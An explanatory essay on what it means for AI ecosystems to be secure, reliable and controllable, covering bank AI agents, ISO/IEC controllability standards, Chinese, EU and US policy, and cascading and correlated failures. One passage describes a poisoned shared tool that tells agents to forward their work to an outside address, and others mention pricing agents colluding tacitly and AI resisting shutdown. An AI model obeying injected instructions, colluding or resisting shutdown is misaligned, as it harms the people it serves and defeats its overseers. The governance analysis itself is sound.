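# Security, Reliability and Controllability as Governance Goals for AI Ecosystems

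## What does it mean for an AI ecosystem to be secure, reliable and controllable?

An AI ecosystem is the set of interdependent developers, models, agents, deployers, users, infrastructure and overseers involved in making and using AI. Governments, standards bodies and researchers increasingly ask that such ecosystems be secure, reliable and controllable. Engineers usually apply these terms to single machines that have an owner and clear boundaries, so the terms need some care when applied to an AI ecosystem, which nobody owns and whose boundaries are disputed.

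### One bank's assistant and everything behind it

In March 2026 the British bank Starling gave its personal current account holders an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little human supervision. A customer types or speaks a request, and Starling Assistant sets up a savings goal with automatic transfers, organises bill payments or divides money among spending pots. The bank built it with Google's Gemini model and runs it on Google Cloud, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank introduces agentic AI assistant* (2026).

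That request involves many parties. Companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC design and manufacture the chips on which AI models run. Cloud providers offer computing capacity for training and operating models, and data firms collect and label training material. The developer builds the model. In this case the developer is Google, which is also the cloud provider. The deployer, here Starling, uses the model in a product or service for its customers. Public bodies oversee the business, including the Financial Conduct Authority in the case of a British bank. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these roles and adds investors, universities, standards bodies and civil-society groups. The stakeholder analysis *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also includes intermediaries, which are firms that adapt or monitor models between developer and deployer,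 though the large infrastructure companies often do this work themselves.

Cen and colleagues treat this as a network rather than a chain, because one company may hold several places in it and data from users can flow back to improve the models upstream. The network can connect organisations that have no dealings with each other. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Huntington Bank Deploy AI-Powered Operating System* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the American bank Huntington introduced a platform for small businesses, also built on Gemini. A fault in the model could affect customers of both banks, and neither bank would find out about the other's problems by checking its own systems.

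Nobody has a full list of who depends on whom. Cen and colleagues made the largest attempt among the works discussed here. Starting from 36 model developers, they searched month by month for public documents, used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 of them, and identified about 9,700 actors. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 were correct on every point, and four of the other five had sources that they could no longer check. The recorded relationships are thus mostly accurate. Missing relationships are the larger worry, because private deals leave no public document, the searches were in English, and coverage is densest around the 36 initial developers.

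### Where the ecosystem ends

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together, use the term "AI ecosystem" narrowly. In *Information technology* (2022), their vocabulary for the field, the clause with that heading covers machine learning, engineering methods, data sources, cloud computing and pools of hardware. A separate clause on stakeholder roles covers producers, customers and authorities. Cen and colleagues do nearly the reverse, mapping organisations as points and technology as what passes between them.

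Stahl (2021) argues in *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* that the boundary of an AI ecosystem depends partly on what the observer wants to achieve. A lawmaker in the European Union will draw it at the Union's border, where the lawmaker's powers end, although the techniques and many of the companies cross that border freely. People also disagree about which technologies belong inside. Stahl notes that the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI also covered quantum computing, while another Commission report that year grouped AI with robotics and the internet of things. Infrastructure is even harder to classify, because AI depends on networks, data storage and electricity, but people outside the AI industry make many of the decisions about them. The same power supply can therefore be seen as part of the ecosystem or as part of its surroundings.

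If the boundary includes only Starling, an outage at Google Cloud is an external misfortune, like a flood. If it also includes the cloud, the outage is a component failure, and one can ask who should have arranged a substitute. The wider definition is more useful for governance because it includes the people who could do something about a failure. However, the wider the boundary, the less of what falls inside it anyone can measure.

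### Reliability and security

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, for a given time and under given conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, adopts a similarly worded definition from an ISO/IEC standard. A claim that a system is reliable can be checked only once someone has specified what the system must do, for how long and in what circumstances. An assistant that pays bills correctly for customers with one account and a regular salary may do worse with a freelancer's irregular income. NIST uses "robustness" for maintaining performance as circumstances vary. Reliability also differs from capability. A system shows capability by completing a task once, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the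 Australian government, reserves "reliability" for success that repeats across trials.

Security is protection against deliberate theft, tampering, misuse and disruption, whereas reliability concerns failures that happen without an adversary. NIST calls an AI system secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that outsiders cannot read or alter what they should not, or take the service down. Common concerns include model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in the data from which a model learns. NIST's definition fits misuse less well. For example, a fraudster who opens a genuine Starling account and has the assistant move stolen money between payees is an authorised user under the access controls.

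### Controllability and its two conditions

A system is controllable if an authorised person or body can intervene in its functioning with the intended effect. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), works this out in detail. ISO/IEC assume that an external controller, not the AI system itself, controls the system. The controller can be a human or another authorised agent, and ISO/IEC deliberately leave open who it should be.

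They then set two conditions. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions so that it moves from one state to another. A state is a stage of operation with its own internal values and outward signs. For a bank's assistant, the states might be waiting for a request, preparing a payment and sending it.

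The first condition depends on observability, the extent to which a controller can learn what state a system is in. A controller can request particular values from the system, receive signals it sends, or watch what it does. At a bank, this might mean a live record of the payments the assistant has prepared. The second condition requires control points, places in the system's interface where an instruction can take effect, such as a switch or a command that freezes outgoing transfers. Staff need both, because without the command they could see a wrong payment leave but not stop it, and without a view of the payments they would not know when to use the command.

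Both conditions are harder to meet for AI than for a pump. ISO/IEC acknowledge that with deep learning, the method behind today's large models, designers cannot determine the full range of outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. They also classify uncertain states as unsafe. Together, these statements seem to imply that whoever controls a large model should expect some unsafe states that nobody has described beforehand. Control can also be lost entirely. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" for a system that can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions, which can happen simply because a connection breaks. The specification also covers methods for testing control.

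Standards writers have not fully settled how to classify controllability. In guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC (2024) put user controllability under usability and the possibility of intervention under security. TS 8200 treats controllability as separate from usability, which concerns the interface a user sees, and covers the mechanisms that make intervention possible. A bank's customers may have a clear "cancel" button even though the bank cannot stop the assistant across all accounts, or the bank may be able to stop it even though customers have no clear button.

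### Why one property does not bring the others

A system can do harm even when it obeys its controller, and not every malfunction is harmful. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish whether a system's state is safe, meaning that it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, from whether the system is operating as specified. In their example, an AI system that evaluates credit applications overestimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and blocks a loan that should have been approved. The system has failed to operate as specified, but in ISO/IEC's view this failure does not put it in an unsafe state.

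The reverse can also happen. Suppose a phone scammer persuades a customer to move her savings to a new payee, and she asks the assistant to do it. The assistant carries out the request exactly as its designers intended, and she loses her savings.

In the credit example, refusing a good loan is a small loss to the lender. The applicant, who may have needed the money to keep a business open, would surely call the refusal an unwanted consequence. "Safe" here reflects the judgement of those who defined the system's states, so testing the system against their definitions would not reveal this disagreement.

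An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can be reliable without being controllable by its developer. If such a model works without fault on thousands of private machines, it is reliable by any definition above. But if its developer then finds that it gives dangerous help to criminals, the developer has no way to send instructions to those copies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that the risks of a model spread irreversibly once its weights are public, and that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Each person who runs a copy can still switch it off, but nobody can switch off all of them, so it makes little sense to call the model controllable or uncontrollable without saying by whom.

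An agent can also be controllable but insecure. Reid and colleagues describe an attack on a shared server from which many organisations' agents fetch a useful tool, such as a feed of market data. The attacker alters the tool so that it still returns the data but adds instructions, such as an order to forward a copy of whatever the agent is working on to an outside address. Some agents comply. Their operators can read the logs and could stop the agents at any moment, so both of ISO/IEC's conditions hold. But the attacker can now give orders too, by exploiting the same readiness to follow instructions that the operators rely on. Only security ensures that whoever controls the agents is authorised to do so.

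### From one system to a society

Starling Assistant is a single agent, and one bank is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for arrangements in which one organisation governs every agent. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and from open environments, where agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

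Banks are already moving beyond the simplest of these arrangements because customers have begun to bring their own agents. Within one week in October 2026, large American banks took the same position that outside agents may view a customer's accounts but may not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). By contrast, the Israeli bank One Zero has announced a connection for agents such as ChatGPT and Claude that will at first provide only information and later allow transactions, according to Globes' *המהלך החדש של וואן זירו*. Such a service has several controllers with different goals. The customer wants the bill paid, the bank wants to prevent fraud, and the agent's developer wants a product that people find useful and that follows the developer's policies. Each of them holds only some of the control points.

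In the open environments, no party could even convene the others. Reid and colleagues find that nobody there has the standing to enforce a shutdown across deployments, and that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. The manifesto *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) makes a similar point about whole populations of agents, whose joint behaviour grows out of local interactions and which nobody can directly specify or control. This is a serious gap under the two conditions of TS 8200, because an ecosystem has no console that shows its state, and no one can issue an instruction that every part of it must execute.

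Observability shared among several parties can partly substitute for control. When Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026, it let the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, had made it. This is a real gain, but recognising an agent does not give them the power to stop it elsewhere. It may be telling that NIST applies the word "resilient" to ecosystems as well as to systems, while ISO/IEC define controllability only as a property of an AI system. Governments use the word "controllability" more freely than ISO/IEC do.

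AI systems also affect people who never chose to use them. A Starling customer can choose whether to use the assistant, but a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into a "nudification" tool has accepted no terms of service and has no provider to change. Bengio and colleagues report that such abuse has greatly increased, partly because open models have made the capability widely available. They add that a malfunction or misuse in one place can do harm anywhere. It matters little to the people harmed that the tool performed as required, that its weights were safe from theft, or that its user could have stopped it at any time.

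Anyone who hears that an AI ecosystem is secure, reliable or controllable should ask what was measured, who measured it, and who must act on the result. For example, if the measure is how often bank assistants make wrong payments, Starling can count the errors in its own app, Google is better placed to notice a fault shared by every bank that builds on Gemini, and a regulator may not hear about either. If the error rate were too high, Starling could withdraw its assistant, Google could change the model, and the regulator could open an inquiry, but each would have some reason to wait for the others.

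## What do governments mean when they adopt these goals?

The phrase "secure, reliable and controllable" has appeared in Chinese policy since at least 2019, when an expert committee on AI governance used it in *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One of the document's eight principles is headed "secure and controllable". In October 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative to make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and fair (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2024). European, American and UN officials more often say "trustworthy".

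Some of the difference comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so English versions of the same phrase vary. "Controllable" is harder to interpret, because officials use it, or words close to it, to mean at least four things: that a person can intervene in a machine, which is roughly what ISO/IEC mean by the term; that a state has authority over firms and the content their systems produce; that a country can do without foreign suppliers; and that humanity keeps control over AI much more capable than today's. A policy that advances one of these aims can hinder another.

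### Doing without foreign suppliers

"Secure and controllable" first drew wide attention abroad as a requirement for the technology that Chinese banks bought. The China Banking Regulatory Commission promoted "secure and controllable" information technology in two 2014 circulars (KPMG, *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China*, 2015). Bitkom's *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation* says that banks had to buy such technology for up to 75% of their networks and systems by 2019, and it predicts that the rule would shut out almost every foreign company. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015), the US Trade Representative thought the rules appeared to require suppliers to disclose source code to the authorities, use intellectual property that Chinese people or entities owned or controlled, buy from "controllable"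 supply chains, and do research in China. On this reading, "controllable" had more to do with who owned a product and where it came from than with whether a bank's staff could stop it.

After foreign governments and companies protested, the regulators suspended the guidelines in April 2015, as the trade association USITO reported in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. But the phrase stayed in use. Chinese banks informally asked vendors whether their products were "secure and controllable", and Chinese vendors put the words in their advertising, although nobody had officially defined them, according to *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. In 2017, draft rules for national security reviews made being "secure and controllable" the test for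 important products in key infrastructure, according to the law firm Hunton.

A definition came in September 2018, when China issued GB/T 36630, a series of recommended standards for scoring IT products. It has a general part and separate parts for processors, operating systems, office software and, in *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018), general-purpose computers. The general part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), bases the score on three rights of the user:

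- **Control over data:** the supplier does not obtain the user's data without authorisation.
- **Control over the product:** the supplier does not operate or manipulate it over the network without authorisation.
- **Choice of product:** the supplier does not exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing updates, withholding reasonable technical support or maliciously cutting off supply.

Control over the product comes closest to controllability in ISO/IEC's sense, but the main concern is to prevent the supplier from accessing the product, whereas ISO/IEC are more concerned with whether the user can intervene in how it operates.

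An assessor first checks any "priority" items, and a product that fails one scores zero. A processor could fail, for example, if a court has confirmed that it infringes intellectual property and the supplier has not remedied the infringement. The assessor then awards points for research and production, the supply chain, and maintenance. The standard for operating systems, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018), has no priority items and uses eight indicators, including design transparency, whether the product can be reproduced, and the supplier's capacity to keep delivering it. It states that the score does not evaluate the product's own security functions or performance, so an operating system with weak access controls could score well. The series mostly measures how far a buyer can depend on a supplier, which differs from both security and controllability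 as engineers use the words.

The Standardization Administration of China calls its scoring indexes "non-discriminatory", but CSIS regards "secure and controllable" as code for favouring local companies. It points to criteria such as whether economic or political factors could influence the supplier's core team. There is no official pass mark, so each buyer can set its own. CSIS seems to have worked partly from drafts, and its industry sources said the drafters had deleted an explicit demand for source code from the final versions.

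CSIS also rejects the assumption that geography matters for security. That seems right for flaws in code, which a domestic programmer can introduce as easily as a foreign one. It is less convincing for supply, because a foreign government can order its companies to stop selling, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips. European and American officials share this worry. European officials speak of "technological sovereignty", and American regulators have barred new telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

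### The state's authority over firms and content

TC260, the committee that managed the GB/T 36630 series, later published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which is guidance rather than law. The framework contains all four of the ideas distinguished above. TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use "unilateral coercive measures" to interrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. It also warns that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security" as well as people's lives and property, and that a model without robust safeguards may produce illegal information.

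TC260 does not use the word "controllable" in either passage. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that the wish to control politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

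Every government that regulates AI claims some authority over firms, and the European Union claims a great deal. Governments differ in why they require firms to control their systems and in who can object. For example, if a chatbot refuses to discuss a political subject that the authorities have banned, the regulator would say the system is controllable and works as required, but the user may see it as a reliable tool of censorship.

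### A person who can step in

Of the texts considered here, the EU's AI Act (2024) gives the most detail on what a human overseer must be able to do. Articles 14 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or lenders use to judge people's creditworthiness. The articles would probably cover ISO/IEC's credit-scoring example, but probably not an assistant that only moves a customer's own money between accounts.

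Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These abilities correspond fairly well to the two conditions in TS 8200, observability and a place to intervene. EU lawmakers added the condition that overseers remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

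Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and developers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, such as those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Developers can achieve it through backups or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity includes protection against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. The two articles come closest to addressing the AI ecosystem where Article 15 mentions interaction with other systems. Otherwise they deal with one system at a time.

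The United States has no equivalent of these articles in federal law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which organisations may follow voluntarily, has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate. NIST does not list "controllable" as a characteristic, but under safety it includes the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour as one of several practical measures. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate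 change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on the still broader goal of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States had proposed and China co-sponsored. The resolution does not define the three adjectives separately. It describes such systems with a further list, including human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, privacy-preserving and respectful of human rights and international law. This gives states a common vocabulary, but not criteria that an auditor could use to pass or fail a system. The resolution covers only non-military uses, and it includes human oversight mainly to protect people affected by automated decisions, for example by having those decisions reviewed.

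TC260 asks for something similar to Article 14. It tells government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to keep AI under "human authorization" and "human control", and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also tells them to audit the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of their systems regularly. The Chinese, European and American texts largely agree that a person should be able to step in, though only the AI Act turns this into detailed legal duties.

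### Humanity's control over advanced AI

The last ethical risk listed in TC260's 2024 framework was that AI might "seize control from humans". Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's national computer emergency centre released in September 2025, gives the subject more prominence. It adds a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, as *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported in the state newspaper China Daily. An appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and Sheehan and Singer note that the proposed measures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

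SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new category in the revised framework for risks to society at large, including lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. The framework also grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. An official involved in the release spoke of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Here "controllable" describes a whole ecosystem, which goes well beyond ISO/IEC's definition.

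In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". He also called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control", listing laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. She doubts that it shows concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is how safety researchers understand the problem. An essay in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives the speech more weight because, she argues, loss of control looks less remote to Beijing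 now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. She too leaves open whether action will follow.

European lawmakers deal with this possibility in the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, not in Articles 14 and 15. The 2025 code of practice for those rules names loss of control as one of four risks that developers should assess. None of NIST's seven characteristics corresponds to this risk.

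### What changed in Singapore

Researchers have tried to agree on priorities across these political lines. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft that a planning committee had based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. After several rounds of comments, the draft became the first Singapore Consensus. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) explain "safe" there as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" and divide research into assessing risks, developing systems and controlling them after deployment. Their section on control ranges from ordinary off-switches to AI that actively resists shutdown. Xi speaks of AI that is "always" under human control, but they treat control over very capable systems as an unsolved research problem. They expect natural limits to such control because human operators think slowly and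 miss details.

After a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, societal resilience became a fourth area of research in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (cited earlier as Bengio and colleagues). The term means society's capacity to withstand and adapt to AI failures and misuse. The 2025 version had covered it in a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. According to the 2026 statement, growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The subtitle still refers to a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", so the contributors added resilience without giving up the older goals.

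The contributors also moved the monitoring of the AI ecosystem from the control section to the new one, leaving the control section to deal with AI systems. This small editorial change fits the difficulty described in the previous section. They now treat the ecosystem as something to watch and prepare for, and reserve control for the systems within it.

The 2026 contributors include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, India's IT ministry and the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Others come from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appeared in the 2025 list. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency. All contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not bind their employers or governments. Agreement was also easier because both editions cover technical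 research and leave out policy, so experts from Huawei and OpenAI, for example, can agree that an off-switch should work without discussing which government may order its use.

### Where the shared words hide disagreement

The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans should have control. Sheehan and Singer write that China's leaders fear AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". Article 14 gives control to someone working for the organisation that uses the system, who can overturn its output to protect another person's health, safety or rights. Both arrangements satisfy "always under human control", but they could give opposite results if an official wanted a system to do something that the person affected had a right to refuse.

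Governments also apply "security" differently to themselves and to their rivals. In the same speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American export controls. Foreign technology companies had made much the same complaint about China's bank rules a decade earlier. Even "reliable" can vary in meaning. The GB/T 36630 series applies it to a supply chain that will keep delivering, whereas NIST applies it to a system that keeps performing as required.

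Open-weight models bring the four aims into direct conflict. TC260's first framework recommended open-source release as a way to strengthen the supply chain. This makes sense for a country that fears being cut off by foreign suppliers, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. But it also means that a model can't be recalled if it proves dangerous. By 2025 TC260 was warning that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find its response unsatisfying because it only proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from open models to the products built on them.

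Xi did not resolve the conflict either. He encouraged open source in the first of his four points and asked for controllable AI in the second. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, concludes that Beijing is not ready to abandon open source, partly because it sees a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers may publish.

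## Why can an ecosystem fail when each system in it works?

The AI Act's rules on oversight and robustness mostly apply to one system at a time, and so do most tests of AI products. This is not enough, because systems that each meet their specification can still do harm through the way they interact, as engineers knew long before AI. A fault in one service can cascade to others that depend on it. Several systems can also fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

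### Harm without a broken part

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents trade and manage electricity on a "smart grid". Agents in homes schedule the heating, the washing machine and the battery. Companies known as virtual power plants pool the spare power of many homes and sell it, while other agents forecast demand and relieve overloaded lines for the network operator. Human operators still run the control centres of real grids, and the researchers constructed the chain of events below, partly from studies of other markets and of simulated agents.

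Some of the trading agents read news and forecasts and place orders based on them. When a forecast of plentiful wind crosses a preset threshold, several agents buy, and the price rises a little. Other agents and some human traders follow price movements, so they buy too. Trade publications report the rise, and the agents that read the news treat the report as a new reason to buy. The price moves away from the cost of generating electricity, then collapses when a power station breaks down or some traders take their profits. The trigger in the scenario is a little odd, because plentiful wind should make electricity cheaper, but any signal that many agents interpret in the same way would have the same effect.

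Each agent in this story buys when its rules require it to, so a test of any single agent would show it working as specified. The failure comes from a feedback loop in which the agents affect the price, the price affects the news, and the news affects the agents. Darius and colleagues argue that even a short period of imitation could be enough to cause the failure, and they do not assume that trading agents would follow a rising price forever. They cite research that found herding in energy markets during oil-price swings, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. That research supports the mechanism, though it concerns market participants in general rather than AI agents.

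Pricing agents can do harm that is harder to notice. Suppose two power companies let software set their prices. The first company's agent tries a slightly higher price. The second company's agent, which monitors its rival's prices, learns that it earns more by following than by undercutting. The first agent then keeps the higher price because it has proved profitable. Customers end up paying close to a cartel's price, although no manager agreed to anything and both agents did their job of raising their owners' profits. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) points out that audits of single agents would not reveal this kind of collusion. It reviews market experiments in which agents built on language models divided up commodities between them without any instruction to collude.

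The computer scientist John Rushby, whose work Darius and colleagues discuss, finds two general ways in which safe components can form an unsafe system. They may interact by a route that nobody anticipated, or behave in an unanticipated way along a known route. Trading agents that influence one another through the trade press are an example of the first. Rival pricing agents are an example of the second, because they are expected to see each other's prices but may learn to use them in ways that nobody anticipated.

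### How a fault spreads

A cascade usually begins when something breaks. Later in the smart-grid scenario, agents must coordinate over low-capacity links, and during training they develop their own compressed signals. These signals work well in ordinary conditions, but people cannot read them. A small software fault, or a false message from an attacker, disrupts the signalling. The agents no longer balance supply and demand properly, some lines overload, and their power shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload in turn. If the blackout reaches the communication network, the operators lose both their view of the grid and their means of sending it commands, which are the two conditions of control in ISO/IEC's specification.

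In a cascading failure, many of the parts that shut down are working correctly. A power line that disconnects itself before it overheats does what its designers intended, but this shifts its load to the next line. AI services can behave similarly. Suppose a cloud outage stops a bank's AI assistant, and its customers all ring the call centre, where another AI agent runs on a different company's model. If the sudden demand slows that model down, other firms that rely on it will be affected too, including some that never used the cloud provider that had the outage.

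Part of the grid scenario has already happened without AI. Darius and colleagues point to the Italian blackout of 2003, when a failure in the electricity grid spread to the communication system because each depended on the other, and this made the blackout worse. The evidence for the steps that involve AI agents is weaker and comes mainly from simulations and laboratory studies.

### Can careful organisations prevent such accidents?

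In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. His normal accident theory rests on two features of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. The other is tight coupling, which means the system has so little slack that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, from an online guide to safety research, describes Perrow as treating the two features as givens that dominate the outcome.

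High reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and others at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid in California, which included a nuclear power station. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of their 1991 paper, some organisations ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organisation theory said was possible. The book *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a description of such organisations as having different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods. Karl Weick and colleagues later emphasised "collective mindfulness", meaning what people do from moment to moment to keep performance reliable.

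If Perrow is right, linking AI agents into fast, dense networks will produce accidents even when every company involved is diligent, and safeguards that add new connections may make the problem worse. The remedy would be to restore some slack, for example by delaying large payments, or to keep certain services apart. If the Berkeley researchers are right, failures can become very rare, and the remedy has more to do with staffing, drills and lines of authority. Their cases apply better to a bank that runs its own agents than to an open network, because nobody has authority over all the agents on the public internet in the way that air traffic controllers have authority over aircraft from many companies.

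The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticises both schools. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) objects to narrow definitions, unclear key concepts and a confusion of reliability with safety. Without an agreed measure of coupling, for example, people may be tempted to call a system tightly coupled only after it has failed. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also consider the findings about high reliability organisations of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

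The more important point for AI is that people confuse reliability with safety. A system can work as specified and still do harm, as the assistant in the phone-scam example did. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from the way the parts interact in their surroundings. Safety is therefore a problem of control. Engineers should work out which states the whole system must never reach and make sure that someone can enforce those limits. In the electricity market, the limit might be how far the price may move in an hour, a rule that testing the trading agents one by one would not produce. The market operator could enforce it by halting trading.

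Of the three accounts, Leveson's fits the herding scenario best because it can explain a failure without a failed part or a careless organisation. But it requires a controller who can observe the whole system and act on it. A market operator can perhaps do this, but where nobody can, Perrow's pessimism is harder to rebut.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers often install several unreliable parts so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose a bank checks payments with three fraud-detection services, each failing 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

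Now suppose that a tenth of each service's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as the same cloud provider or a flaw in the same underlying model. Each service still fails 1% of the time, but that 1% now consists of 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.9% from causes of its own. The chance that all three fail together becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The shared cause accounts for almost all of it, because the services' separate failures coincide less than once in a million times. A modest overlap has made joint failure a thousand times more likely.

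If failures were independent, adding a fourth service would cut the odds of all four failing at once to one in a hundred million. With the shared cause, the odds stay at about one in a thousand, and eliminating half of each service's own failures would barely change them. Each service is 99% reliable whether or not the failures share a cause, so a bank that tests its services separately cannot tell whether they do.

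Training data can be a shared cause too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several models that classify people, for instance as suitable or unsuitable for a loan. If each model learns from its own independent sample of data, the chance that all of them misjudge the same person is the product of their separate error rates, as with the independent fraud checks. If they all learn from one sample, a gap in it can lead all of them to misjudge the same person. For example, if a group of creditworthy people makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain none of them about 37% of the time, leaving every model trained on it without evidence that such applicants repay. Training more models on the same sample doesn't help, but using a sample of 5,000 people does, because it misses the group less than 1% of the time.

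Some errors come instead from chance during training, such as the order in which a model processes examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for learning methods with a certain kind of stability, models retrained on the same data with fresh randomness are much less likely to fail together as their number grows. Anyone who wants models that fail independently therefore needs to know what causes their errors.

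### How alike are the models?

Monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. A buyer might try to avoid it by choosing models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference that makes, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions.

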